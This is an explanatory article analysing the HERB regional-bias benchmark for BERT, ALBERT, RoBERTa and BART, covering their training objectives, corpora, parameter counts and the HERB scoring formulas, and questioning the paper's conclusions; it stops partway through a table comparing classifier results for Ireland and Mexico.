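# What drives regional bias in pre-trained language models: training corpus, parameter count or training objective

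## Regional bias and the four models compared

Regional bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model treats people or places according to geography. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and developers often build other software from one, such as programs that sort film reviews or flag hate speech. If the probabilities are skewed differently for people from Ghana than for people from Norway, the bias can carry over into that software.

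In *HERB*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and BART for regional bias and looked for the reason their scores differed so much. They concluded that neither the training text nor the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers stored in a model) was the main factor. They suggested that BART's low score was due to its training objective, the task it was trained to perform. But the four models differ in quite a few other ways, so it is uncertain whether comparing them can support that conclusion.

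### Three things under one name

"Regional bias" can refer to at least three measurable things.

HERB (Hierarchical Regional Bias evaluation) measures association bias, which is how unevenly a model links descriptive words to people from different regions. Li and colleagues fill in the template "People in ___ are ___" with a place and a description, then compute the likelihood the model assigns to the resulting sentence. With "bald" as the description, RoBERTa gives a low likelihood for many European countries and a high one for the United Kingdom. This difference isn't thought to reflect actual hair loss. "Bald" is a mild insult at most, but HERB measures unevenness whether or not the description is unkind.

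Geographical erasure occurs when a language model gives a country much less probability than its share of the relevant population warrants. In a hypothetical case, 8 percent of the world's English speakers live in a country, but a model completing the sentence "I live in ___" gives that country's name a probability of 0.2 percent. The model has underpredicted the country without stereotyping anyone.

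A model can also perform worse on text written in a regional variety of English, even when the text never mentions the region. In Indian English, "They preponed the meeting to Monday" means that they moved the meeting to an earlier day. A model trained on little Indian English might treat "preponed" as a mistake for "postponed" and interpret the sentence as saying that the meeting was moved later.

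A model can easily have one of these biases without the others. For example, it could badly underpredict Nigeria and still attach the same adjectives to Nigerians as to Belgians. Evidence about what causes one kind is therefore only indirect evidence about the others. The HERB comparison covers only association bias, so its conclusions are limited to that kind.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

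Developers pre-trained all four models by giving each one a task on a large body of ordinary text (the corpus) and adjusting it until it did the task well. The text itself supplied the right answers, so nobody had to label it. Other people can then adapt a pre-trained model to a job such as sorting reviews, a much shorter process called fine-tuning.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers by which it multiplies its input to reach an answer. They start out random, and after each batch of examples the training program adjusts them slightly towards values that would have produced a better answer. Each adjustment is called a training step. A released set of finished parameters is called a checkpoint, and a single model name often covers several checkpoints with different training histories.

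The training objective determines what counts as a better prediction. For a missing-word task, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. The penalty is about 1.6 if that probability was 0.2 and about 3.9 if it was 0.02. Training lowers the average penalty over the corpus. This average doesn't measure fairness between regions, so if the corpus mentions a region mostly in connection with war, the model lowers its penalty by giving war-related words a higher probability when that region appears.

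Before any of this, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model works with. Its vocabulary is fixed, with 30,000 to 50,000 entries in these models. Common words have their own entries, while rarer words are split into pieces. BERT's developers give the example of "flightless", which becomes "flight" and "less". Among place names, "Canada" is very likely one token, while "Tapachula", a Mexican city in Li and colleagues' tests, is very likely several. Tokenizers can also discard information. ALBERT's ignores capital letters, so the model receives the same input for "Turkey" and "turkey".

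### What each model learned to do

Two short sentences will serve as the sample for all four models: "My aunt runs a bakery in Lima. It opens before dawn."

Google's BERT is the oldest of the four, and the other three are defined by contrast with it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on two tasks at once, one of which is masked language modelling. The training program picks 15 percent of the tokens at random and usually blanks them out, so that the model receives, for example, "My aunt runs a ___ in Lima" and has to supply "bakery". The model can use the words on both sides of the gap, including "Lima", so training on a few billion words would plausibly tie place names to occupations and adjectives.

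BERT's training replaces only 80 percent of the chosen tokens with blanks. It replaces another 10 percent with a random word ("My aunt runs a glacier in Lima") and leaves the last 10 percent unchanged, but the model must still predict the original in each case. Devlin and colleagues did this because blanks never occur in the text that people later feed to the model. The unchanged tokens make up 1.5 percent of the text. They are the only cases in which BERT is trained to give a probability to a correct word that is already in its input, and HERB uses that kind of probability.

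BERT's other training task is next sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the corpus. Half the time it did, as with "My aunt runs a bakery in Lima" and "It opens before dawn". In the other half, the second stretch comes from a random place in the corpus, such as "The treaty ended the war in 1648". Despite the task's name, the stretches are typically much longer than one sentence. After training, BERT is right 97 to 98 percent of the time.

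ALBERT, also from Google, keeps the masking but replaces next sentence prediction with sentence order prediction. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, argued that next sentence prediction is too easy because a random stretch of text is usually on a different topic, as when a passage about a bakery is followed by one about a treaty. In sentence order prediction, the model gets two consecutive stretches and must tell whether they are in the right order or swapped. An example of a swapped pair is "It opens before dawn. My aunt runs a bakery in Lima." Both stretches share a topic, so the model has to use other clues, such as the fact that "It" needs something to refer back to. The experiments supported the argument. A model trained on next sentence prediction scored 52.0 percent on the ordering task, close to guessing, while one trained on ordering scored 78.9 percent on next sentence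 prediction.

ALBERT's masking also differs slightly. It masks one, two or three consecutive whole words, with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 respectively, so it might mask all of "runs a bakery" at once.

RoBERTa, from Facebook, is trained only to fill in masked words. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) set out to replicate BERT carefully and found that removing next sentence prediction matched or slightly improved results on downstream tasks. For the sample passage, RoBERTa therefore only fills in blanks such as "My aunt runs a ___ in Lima". Its training program also chooses new blanks each time the model sees a text, whereas BERT's fixed them in advance in ten versions of each text, so BERT saw each version about four times.

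RoBERTa differs more from BERT in its training data and length of training. It trained on about 160GB of text, ten times as much as BERT. That includes the 16GB of books and Wikipedia used to train BERT. The rest is 76GB of news articles from 2016 to 2019, 38GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and 31GB of story-like web text. Nearly half the corpus is news, which presumably mentions countries in different contexts than an encyclopaedia does. RoBERTa also trained for 500,000 steps on batches of about 8,000 sequences, or roughly four billion sequences. BERT trained on 256 million, most of them shorter.

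BART, also from Facebook, has both an encoder and a decoder. The other three models have only an encoder, which takes in a whole text at once and produces a representation of each token. BART's decoder writes text from left to right, using the encoder's output. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) damaged a text, fed it to the encoder, and trained the decoder to write out the original.

They chose two ways to corrupt the text. Text infilling replaces runs of tokens, three long on average, with a single blank each. "My aunt ___ in Lima" has lost three words, but the blank doesn't show how many. About one run in twenty has length zero, so some blanks are inserted where nothing was deleted. Sentence permutation shuffles the sentences. With both applied, the encoder might receive "It opens before dawn. My aunt ___ in Lima", and the decoder has to produce "My aunt runs a bakery in Lima.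 It opens before dawn."

BART is thus scored on every word of the original, while BERT is scored only on the chosen 15 percent. The recipe that Lewis and colleagues describe for the large version of BART masks 30 percent of the tokens, so the decoder mostly copies words that the encoder received intact. BERT does little of this copying in training.

Li and colleagues cite another kind of damage, document rotation, when they explain BART's low score. Rotation picks a token at random and moves everything before it to the end of the text: "in Lima. It opens before dawn. My aunt runs a bakery". Lewis and colleagues tried it on small models, where on its own it did worse than any other kind of damage. They did not use it to train the large model.

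The table gives the specifications of the four versions that Li and colleagues scored. "Base" is the smaller standard size in each family. The entries come from the papers that introduced the models, where those papers cover the released checkpoint. The details for ALBERT version 2 come from its release notes, and the totals for RoBERTa and BART come from Li and colleagues.

| | BERT-base | ALBERT-base-v2 | RoBERTa-base | BART-base |
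|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 12 million | 125 million | 140 million |
| Architecture | Encoder | Encoder with shared weights | Encoder | Encoder and decoder |
| Layers | 12 | 12 (one layer, applied 12 times) | 12 | 6 encoder, 6 decoder |
| Corpus and size | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, 16GB | Version 1: same as BERT. Version 2: additional data, unnamed, size not given | BERT's corpus plus news, web pages and stories, 160GB | Undocumented |
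| Objective | Masked words; next sentence prediction | Masked words; sentence order prediction | Masked words | Infilling and sentence shuffling (documented for BART-large) |
| Tokenizer | WordPiece, 30,000 entries | SentencePiece, 30,000 entries | Byte-level byte-pair encoding, 50,000 entries | Same type as RoBERTa (documented for BART-large) |
| Training steps | 1 million | 10 million | 500,000 | Undocumented |

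Even among the well-documented models, no two differ in only one row. The closest pair, BERT and RoBERTa, share an architecture and the masking task but differ in corpus, tokenizer, training length and whether they train on a second task.

BART has 140 million parameters and BERT has 110 million. About 15 million of the difference comes from BART's larger vocabulary, since each extra token needs its own embedding. Most of the rest comes from the cross-attention weights that connect BART's decoder to its encoder, rather than from greater depth.

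### Why 12 million parameters cost nearly as much as 110 million

Of the four models, ALBERT differs most in parameter count. It has about a ninth as many parameters as BERT but does nearly as much computation on each sentence.

Most of BERT-base's parameters are in its vocabulary table and its twelve layers. The table holds 768 numbers for each of 30,000 tokens, about 23 million in total. In each layer, every token's representation takes in information from the other tokens. Each layer has roughly 7.1 million parameters, with about 2.4 million for computing how relevant tokens are to each other and 4.7 million for transforming the result. The twelve layers total about 85 million parameters, and adding the table gives 108 million, the total Lan and colleagues report for BERT-base (Devlin and colleagues round it to 110 million).

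ALBERT uses fewer parameters for both the vocabulary table and the layers. Its vocabulary table holds only 128 numbers per token, and a small extra matrix expands those to 768. Together they have 30,000 × 128 + 128 × 768, or about 3.9 million, parameters. ALBERT also stores only one layer, with 7.1 million parameters, and applies it twelve times, using each output as the next input. That makes 11 million parameters, and a few small components bring the total to the 12 million that Lan and colleagues report.

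Soricut and Lan (2019) explained in the Google blog post *ALBERT* that the model shares parameters across layers because the layers of a network like BERT often learned to perform similar operations, so storing twelve separate sets looked redundant. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, sharing all parameters across layers cut an otherwise identical model from 89 million parameters to 12 million and lowered its average score on five language tests from 81.6 to 80.1.

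Sharing parameters across layers saves ALBERT storage, but it doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. Each of the twelve passes still multiplies every token's representation by all 7.1 million of the layer's parameters, so ALBERT-base and BERT-base both do about 85 million multiplications per token in their layers. In Lan and colleagues' timings, ALBERT-base processed training text about 1.2 times as fast as BERT-base, with a ninth of the parameters. The largest ALBERT has fewer parameters than BERT-large, 235 million against 334 million, but trains at about a third of the speed.

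ALBERT is a poor stand-in for a small model when studying what drives regional bias. Comparing it with BERT gives some evidence about the effect of storing fewer distinct parameters while keeping computation roughly fixed, but very little about the effect of shrinking a model in the usual way, by removing layers or making them narrower.

### Do the corpus labels match the released checkpoints?

Li and colleagues compare two pairs of models to argue that the training corpus isn't the main factor in regional bias. They list BERT-base and ALBERT-base-v2 as trained on one set of texts (books and Wikipedia) and RoBERTa-base and BART-base as trained on another (the 160GB collection). The bias scores differ within each pair, so if these corpus labels are right, the same corpus evidently doesn't guarantee the same bias.

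Devlin and colleagues name BERT's training corpus, and Liu and colleagues report results for a RoBERTa-base model trained on all their data for 500,000 steps.

The ALBERT label fits version 1. The models that Lan and colleagues compare with BERT learned from the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, for 125,000 steps. But Li and colleagues scored version 2, which Google released on 30 December 2019. The release notes on GitHub's *ALBERT* page list three changes to every model in the family: additional training data, much longer training, and no dropout. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step and is commonly used to keep a model from memorising the corpus. The version 2 base model trained for 10 million steps, eighty times as many as before. If the batch size stayed at version 1's 4,096 sequences, the model processed around 160 times as many sequences as BERT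 did.

The notes don't name the additional data, but they contain a fairly strong hint. According to the notes, versions 1 and 2 of the largest ALBERT differ only in the number of training steps. The version 1 scores they list for that model match those in Lan and colleagues' paper for a model trained on BERT's corpus plus the extra text used to train RoBERTa and XLNet (another 2019 model). If only the steps changed, version 2 of the largest model used the same extended corpus, and it would be strange for Google to have assembled a different one for the base model. ALBERT-base-v2 was therefore probably trained on most or all of RoBERTa's corpus, though this is an inference and nobody at Google seems to have stated it in writing.

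The wrong label could easily have come from the *ALBERT Base v2* page on Hugging Face, the company from which most researchers download these models. Hugging Face staff wrote the page's description because the developers had not supplied one. The description mentions that version 2 had additional training data, but its training data section lists only BookCorpus and English Wikipedia.

BART-base's training is less clear. Lewis and colleagues describe base-size models, trained on books and Wikipedia for a million steps to compare objectives, and a large model, trained on RoBERTa's 160GB of data for 500,000 steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the downloadable base checkpoint was trained in one of these ways or in a third. The description on Hugging Face's *BART (base-sized model)* page, again not written by the developers, gives neither a corpus nor a number of steps. Keras' *BartBackbone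 model* page, part of a programming library's documentation, lists BART-base's corpus as books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But it cites no source, and its entry for BART-large has identical wording, so someone may have copied the description from one entry to the other.

The corpus of BART-base is therefore undocumented. Li and colleagues may well be right that it matches RoBERTa's, since a developer releasing two sizes of a model would usually train both on the same text. But if the checkpoint came from the base-size trials, BART-base was trained on the same corpus as BERT, which is a tenth the size of RoBERTa's.

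The release notes contradict the claim that one of the two pairs shares a corpus, and nothing confirms it for the other. If the inference about ALBERT's extra data holds, ALBERT-base-v2 should be grouped with RoBERTa rather than BERT, and the two models with the highest HERB scores would have been trained on largely the same text.

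## How the HERB score measures regional bias

HERB represents each place as a list of 112 numbers, one per description, and scores a model by how much these lists differ between places. Li and colleagues compare cities within a country, countries within a continent and continents with each other, then combine the results into one score for the whole Earth. This takes many thousands of test sentences, but under the published formulas the overall score depends almost entirely on the fewer than 800 that name a continent.

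### The test sentences

HERB builds each sentence by putting one region and one description into its template, as in "People in Kenya are thoughtful". The country names come from geonamescache, a programming library of place names that also lists territories such as Greenland as countries.

The 112 descriptions cover five topics: occupation (20 entries, such as "nurse"), intelligence (25, such as "shrewd"), appearance (25, such as "plump"), strength (23, such as "timid") and morality (19, such as "treacherous"). "Weak" and "strong" appear under both appearance and strength, so there are 110 different words.

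Li and colleagues adapted most of these words from other researchers' lists for studying gender bias, so the list includes "hairdresser", "nanny" and "voluptuous" but no word for poor, rich, violent or lazy, which are common in stereotypes about regions. A model could absorb all of those stereotypes with no direct effect on its score.

Some entries also don't fit the template and produce ungrammatical sentences, such as "People in Kenya are nurse" and "People in Kenya are succeed". The grammar is equally bad for every region, so it probably doesn't favour any of them, but the likelihood of such a sentence is hard to interpret.

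### Unmasked likelihood

BERT fills gaps in sentences rather than writing them, so it has no obvious way to give the likelihood of a whole sentence. Earlier bias tests hid a word and measured the probability the model gave it. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, objected that a gap often has many reasonable fillings, as in "The chess player was ___". On sentences like this, the three models they tested produced one of the two expected words only 2 or 3 percent of the time, so comparing the tiny probabilities of those two words is unreliable. Hiding a word also favours common words, which get a high probability in almost any context.

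Their alternative, unmasked likelihood, hides nothing. The model receives the full sentence, and at each position it still gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The method looks up the probability of the token that is really there, takes the logarithm, and averages over the sentence:

f(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ log P(wₜ | S)

Here S is the sentence, |S| is the number of tokens in it, and wₜ is the token at position t. The result is zero if the model is certain of every token, and it becomes more negative as the model becomes less certain.

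A model can be uncertain of a word it can see, because it predicts each token from a compressed representation of the sentence, and the compression loses information. On one set of sentences, Kaneko and Bollegala found that RoBERTa-large recovered 99.5 percent of the visible tokens they checked, ALBERT-large 88 percent and BERT-base 83 percent. When they shuffled the words in each sentence, these figures fell by 7 to 19 percentage points. So the probability of a visible word depends partly on how well it suits the words around it, and the method needs this dependence to detect associations.

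They also proposed a version that gives more weight to the tokens that receive the most attention from the model, since words like "in" reveal little about bias. HERB uses the unweighted version, so in a five-token sentence the description makes up only a fifth of the average, the same as "in".

Kaneko and Bollegala applied their measure to pairs of sentences, such as one describing all people from Morocco as thieves and another describing them as kind. Their bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype the higher likelihood, so 50 percent means no overall preference. BERT scored 55 percent on 159 pairs about nationality. Li and colleagues kept the likelihood formula for HERB but dropped the pairs, so HERB has no sentences labelled as stereotypes and no equivalent of the 50 percent mark.

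### A worked example

Suppose an invented country has three cities, Ostrel, Belmark and Quillodin, and the list of descriptions has only two words, "loyal" and "shy".

For "People in Ostrel are loyal", a model gives a probability of 0.95 to each of "People", "in" and "are", 0.40 to "Ostrel" and 0.65 to "loyal". The average of the five logarithms is −0.30. For "People in Ostrel are shy", the average is −0.40. For Belmark, the average is −0.40 with "loyal" and −0.30 with "shy", so the model links its people with shyness more than with loyalty.

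For Quillodin, as for Ostrel, "loyal" scores 0.10 higher than "shy". But the name "Quillodin" is unusual, and the model gives it a probability of only about 0.05, compared with 0.40 for "Ostrel". That lowers both of Quillodin's averages by about 0.40.

HERB then scales each city's vector, or list of numbers, to a length of 1 by dividing each number by the vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

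| City | "Loyal" | "Shy" | Length | Scaled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.50 | (−0.60, −0.80) |
| Belmark | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.50 | (−0.80, −0.60) |
| Quillodin | −0.70 | −0.80 | 1.06 | (−0.66, −0.75) |

The last step is to measure the straight-line distance between each pair of scaled vectors. Ostrel and Belmark are 0.28 apart, Belmark and Quillodin 0.21, and Ostrel and Quillodin 0.08. Li and colleagues call the average of these distances, 0.19, the sparseness of the cluster. This is the simplest form of their score, and it would be zero if all three cities had the same vector.

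The distance of 0.08 between Ostrel and Quillodin comes entirely from one city having a rare name, since the model favours "loyal" over "shy" by the same margin in both cities. Scaling would have removed the effect if the rare name had doubled both of that city's numbers. But the rare name lowers both by the same amount, which brings their ratio closer to 1 and changes the direction of the vector. Part of any HERB score may therefore reflect how easily a model recovers place names, rather than what it associates with the people who live there.

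### Inconsistency without hostility

A model that gives "treacherous" the same very high likelihood for every place has a HERB score of zero if its likelihoods for the other words don't vary by place either. A model that varies only in how strongly it links people from different places with "brilliant" has a score above zero, even though the word is a compliment.

HERB also does not compare a model's likelihoods with any facts. That seems reasonable for "treacherous", since no country has a known rate of treachery, but countries do differ in how many of their people are "healthy" or "fat". A model whose likelihoods matched health statistics perfectly would score worse than one that had learned nothing about health in different countries.

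It's also unclear how much the meanings of the words matter. Li and colleagues checked ALBERT's score by replacing the words in one topic at a time with their nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which places words used in similar contexts close together. The overall score never changed by more than about 5 percent, so they concluded that HERB is robust to the choice of words.

But many of the replacements don't describe people. "Bald" became "eagle", "athletic" became "basketball", "fat" became "calories" and "pretty" became "quite", which produced sentences like "People in Kenya are calories". Replacing all 25 appearance words in this way raised the score by 2 percent. A huge change was unlikely because the other 87 words stayed the same, but if the score measures stereotypes about appearance, it should probably have changed more than that.

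Removing the 23 strength words altogether had a larger effect, lowering ALBERT's overall score by 11 percent. Removing the words for any other topic changed it by less than 3 percent.

### From cities to the whole Earth

Li and colleagues wanted the score to take smaller places into account because testing only a continent's name can miss differences within the continent. For example, RoBERTa gives "Europe" a fairly low likelihood with "bald" but gives the United Kingdom a high one.

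HERB therefore calculates the bias of each city first. A city's bias is the distance between its vector and the average vector of all the cities in its country. For Belmark, this distance is 0.16.

Each country then gets a combined vector V:

V = v + α ∘ v̄

The first part, v, comes from sentences that name the country itself. The second part, v̄, is the average of its cities' vectors. The symbol ∘ means that HERB multiplies each of the 112 numbers in that average by its own weight, αᵢ, before adding it. The weights come from this formula:

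αᵢ = e^cᵢ / (e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₁₁₂)

Here cᵢ is the average difference between the cities on description i alone. The formula is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, with larger numbers getting larger weights. It is meant to give the most weight to the descriptions on which the cities differ most. A continent's vector combines its own sentences with the average of its countries in the same way.

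The bias score C of a country, a continent or the Earth comes from the distances between the places one level below it:

C = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ (w × distance between the two places)

The sum runs over all pairs of places. The weights w come from another softmax, so they add up to one, and pairs whose places have higher bias scores get more weight. In the invented country, the three pairs have weights between 0.31 and 0.36. The weighted distances add up to 0.193, and dividing by the number of pairs, three, gives a final score of 0.064.

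Li and colleagues also tried a variant in which w depends on the likelihood the model assigns to each place name on its own, so that more likely names count for more. This changed the overall scores of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa by less than half a percent. BART's overall score rose by more than 50%, from 0.57 to 0.87 thousandths, although its scores for individual continents hardly changed. Either BART assigns much higher likelihoods to some continents' names than to others, or the table contains an error.

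### How little the smaller places count

The weights α add up to one however many descriptive words there are. With two words, as in the invented country, each weight is 0.5, and the cities count half as much as the country's own sentences. With 112 words, the average weight is 1/112, or about 0.009.

The cᵢ values are tiny, so they can't vary enough to make any weight large. Li and colleagues also published average distances calculated without the hierarchy, and the largest for any continent in any model is 0.104. The average difference on one description can't be larger than the average distance over all of them. With that limit in the formula, every weight for a continent falls between 0.008 and 0.010.

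So a continent's combined vector is its own vector plus less than 1 percent of the average vector of its countries. The countries change the distances between continents by only around 1 percent, unless their averages are much further apart than the continents' own vectors. Cities don't affect the continents' combined vectors, because the average uses each country's original vector rather than the one that includes its cities.

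Smaller places can also affect the overall score through the pair weights w, but this effect is even weaker. These weights depend on the continents' bias scores, which are all below 0.001. For the six continents with published scores, the largest pair weight exceeds the smallest by less than 0.1%.

The overall HERB score is therefore very nearly the average distance between the continents' own vectors, divided by the number of pairs of continents. Those vectors come from 672 sentences like "People in Europe are loyal" for six continents, or 784 with Antarctica. The United Kingdom's odd result for "bald", the kind of case the hierarchy was meant to catch, has almost no influence on the overall score.

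With so few names, the wording of each name may affect the result quite a lot. "North America" and "South America" are two words long, so the description makes up a smaller share of the average. "Oceania" is presumably much rarer in the training text than "Europe". Some of the distance between continents could again be due to the Quillodin effect.

This analysis is calculated from the published formulas, and the program that produced the scores might differ from them. But the published numbers fit reasonably well. BERT's overall score is 0.00232. Seven continents make 21 pairs, and multiplying the score by 21 to undo the division gives an average distance of 0.049, compared with BERT's plain average distance of 0.045 over all regions. Six continents make 15 pairs and give 0.035, which is further off but still similar in size.

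### Why all four models rank the continents alike

In all four models, North America has the highest HERB score, followed by South America and then Oceania. The plain distances don't rank the regions the same way across models, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about the hierarchy.

The formulas may offer a simpler explanation. The pair weights w already add up to one, so the weighted sum of distances is an average. HERB then divides this average by the number of pairs, as if it were a total. A continent with n countries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a continent with few countries gets a high score whatever the model has learned. If the invented country had twelve cities with the same average distance between them, it would have 66 pairs and its score would drop from 0.064 to 0.003.

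Without the hierarchy, BERT's distances are nearly the same for every continent, ranging from 0.0413 for North America to 0.0479 for Oceania. In the hierarchical scores, North America's is 14 times as high as Africa's. The countries' cities hardly change the vectors, so most of that gap must come from the division.

However, the division doesn't explain why North America comes first, since it has far more countries and territories than South America. The table below compares BERT's published scores with the scores the formula would give if the average distance were 0.044 on every continent. The counts follow standard country codes, and those in geonamescache may differ by one or two. Both sets of scores are in thousandths.

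| Continent | Countries and territories | Pairs | Expected score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 60 | 1,770 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Asia | 53 | 1,378 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Europe | 52 | 1,326 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| North America | 41 | 820 | 0.054 | 0.319 |
| Oceania | 26 | 325 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| South America | 14 | 91 | 0.484 | 0.106 |

The formula reproduces the published scores fairly well for Africa, Asia and Europe. For North America, South America and Oceania, the published scores are roughly the right sizes but in the wrong rows. The 0.319 would fit South America, the 0.106 Oceania and the 0.045 North America. The scores for the other three models follow the same pattern.

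The most likely explanation is that the paper's column headings are in the wrong order. The scores fit if they run alphabetically by continent code (AF, AS, EU, NA, OC, SA), but the published headings end with OC, SA, NA. It is less likely that Li and colleagues used an unusual selection of countries. If BERT's plain distances are taken at face value, the published scores would require about 17 countries in North America and about 30 in South America, which has only 14.

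If the headings are wrong, South America ranks first, Oceania second and North America third, which is the order from fewest countries to most. Either way, the ranking is poor evidence that language models are more biased about one continent than another.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. All four models have the same number of pairs, so the division shrinks their overall scores by the same factor and can't change their order. But the order still depends on how each model handles six or seven continent names.

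## What the four-model comparison found

The overall HERB scores, multiplied by 1,000, are 3.30 for ALBERT, 3.23 for RoBERTa, 2.32 for BERT and 0.57 for BART. BERT's score is roughly 30 percent lower than those of ALBERT and RoBERTa, and BART's is less than a fifth of either.

Li and colleagues concluded from these numbers that neither corpus nor parameter count is the main factor, and that sharing a corpus doesn't guarantee the same bias.

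### What the two pairs can prove

The argument compares the models in pairs, according to the corpus that Li and colleagues list for each.

| Listed corpus | Higher score | Lower score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, news, web pages and stories | RoBERTa (125 million parameters): 3.23 | BART (140 million): 0.57 | 5.6 |
| Books and Wikipedia | ALBERT (12 million): 3.30 | BERT (110 million): 2.32 | 1.4 |

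The most informative comparison is between RoBERTa and BART, which are close in size and, if their corpus label is right, learned from the same text. Yet one has a bias score 5.6 times as high as the other's. In that case, corpus and size can't explain the gap. The cause could be the training objective, as Li and colleagues suggest, or another difference between the two models.

The comparison is weaker evidence that corpus and size aren't the main factors. Models with the same corpus and size can still differ in bias because of some other factor, but this doesn't show that corpus and size matter little. Testing that would require changing each one while keeping everything else the same.

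Among these models, the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa comes closest to testing the effect of the training corpus. RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text and scores 1.4 times as high. The extra text could explain all of that difference or none of it, because the two models also differ in tokenizer, training length and objective.

The natural comparison for parameter count is BERT against ALBERT, which has a higher bias score with a ninth of the parameters. This contradicts a simple rule that bigger models are more biased. But ALBERT probably learned from more text than its label suggests, so the difference in corpus could be hiding a real effect of size.

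The comparison does support the narrower claim that, among these four models, some factor other than corpus and size seems to have affected regional bias more than either did. Even this depends on BART's score being accurate and comparable with the others.

### How firm the ranking is

ALBERT's lead over RoBERTa is only about 2 percent, and it disappears when Li and colleagues score the models without the hierarchy. The non-hierarchical score averages the distances between all the regions' vectors, so it uses far more place names than the overall HERB score.

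| Model | HERB (× 1,000) | HERB, weighted by likelihood of place names (× 1,000) | Plain distance, all regions | Plain distance, lowest and highest continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 3.23 | 3.22 | 0.0995 | 0.0804–0.1038 |
| ALBERT | 3.30 | 3.32 | 0.0743 | 0.0690–0.0775 |
| BERT | 2.32 | 2.33 | 0.0454 | 0.0413–0.0479 |
| BART | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.0187 | 0.0166–0.0347 |

On plain distance, RoBERTa scores a third higher than ALBERT. The continent ranges in the last column don't overlap, with RoBERTa's highest, followed by ALBERT's, BERT's and BART's. This is probably the paper's best evidence for any ranking of the models. Even with the hierarchy, RoBERTa scores higher than ALBERT on four of the six continents.

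BART comes last in every column. The ratio between RoBERTa and BART is 5.6 on the main score, 5.3 on plain distance and 3.7 on the weighted variant. For plain distance on individual continents, it ranges from 2.6 to 6.3. However, all the scores use the same template, words and likelihood formula. If the formula suits BART badly, they all share that fault, and their agreement is weak evidence.

The choice of descriptive words also affects the top two places. The table gives ALBERT's scores when Li and colleagues removed or replaced one topic's words at a time.

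| Topic changed | ALBERT's score with the words removed | ALBERT's score with the words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Intelligence | 3.29 | 3.22 |
| Appearance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Strength | 2.94 | 3.26 |
| Morality | 3.40 | 3.46 |

Removing the strength words lowers ALBERT's score by 0.37, nearly five times its lead over RoBERTa. Replacing the intelligence words also takes it just below RoBERTa's 3.23. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the test on RoBERTa, whose score might have fallen as well, so it's unclear whether RoBERTa would score higher than ALBERT under the same changes. ALBERT's lead over BERT seems more secure, since its lowest score in the table is well above BERT's 2.32.

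Some of the differences in scores may also be due to chance. A model's parameters start out random, so training BERT twice with the same recipe would produce two slightly different models, presumably with different HERB scores. Li and colleagues scored only one checkpoint per model and gave no error bars. Chance is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap, but it might explain a gap of 1.4 times.

### The hate-speech test

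A difference in association bias matters more if it affects software built on these models. To check whether it does, Li and colleagues used hatespeech18, a set of posts from a white supremacist forum, labeled to show which are hateful. They put "I am from [region]" before each post and looked at how classifiers responded.

The first test used a publicly available hate speech classifier. Adding "I am from Ireland" to the 478 test posts raised the estimated probability of hate speech for 48 of them and lowered it for 430. Adding "I am from Uganda" raised it for 327 and lowered it for 151. The average change was only four or five percentage points, but over all countries the added sentence reduced accuracy from 88.1 to 84.3 percent. In a similar test on film reviews, adding "The cast is from [region]" reduced accuracy by just 0.1 points.

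The classifier treats Ugandans and Irish people differently, but it may not have learned this in pre-training. On a white supremacist forum, African countries presumably come up mostly in hostile posts. Fine-tuning on those posts could easily teach a classifier to treat the name of an African country as a sign of hate speech.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the same dataset and counted how often the added sentence changed the label. The percentages below are averages over all countries.

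| Model | HERB (× 1,000) | Changed from "not hate" to "hate" | Changed from "hate" to "not hate" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 3.30 | 1.79% | 4.73% | 6.52% |
| RoBERTa | 3.23 | 0.33% | 4.94% | 5.27% |
| BART | 0.57 | 1.01% | 1.30% | 2.31% |
| BERT | 2.32 | 0.07% | 1.36% | 1.44% |

BERT, rather than BART, changed least, and the ratio between RoBERTa and BART fell from 5.6 to 2.3. A change from "not hate" to "hate" could get a harmless post deleted because its writer mentioned a country. BART made this change three times as often as RoBERTa and 14 times as often as BERT.

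Li and colleagues consider this ranking similar to HERB's and attribute the mismatch to instability in the models. The two rankings differ only in the order of BERT and BART, and the difference between those two models is tiny, about four posts out of 478. But with four models, a random order would match HERB's at least this well one time in six.

A more basic problem is that the test had no control sentence. Any harmless opening might make a hateful post look milder, so "I am writing this at home" might have had much the same effect as naming a country. All four classifiers did change "hate" to "not hate" more often than the reverse. A classifier that reacted strongly but identically to every country would do badly in this table despite having no regional bias.

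Comparing countries with each other avoids this problem, and we can do this for Ireland and Mexico using the published numbers. Li and colleagues also give each average with one of these countries left out, so we can calculate that country's own figure by subtraction. For example, the share of posts that ALBERT changed to "hate" is 1.7914 percent over all countries and 1.7944 percent without Ireland. With about 250 countries, Ireland's own share must be about 1.04 percent, or five posts. All 16 figures calculated this way are very close to whole numbers of posts, which is a good sign that the method works.

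| Model | Ireland: changed to "hate" | Ireland: changed to "not hate" | Mexico: changed to "hate" | Mexico: changed to "not hate" | Extra "hate" labels for Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 5 | 22 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| BERT | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
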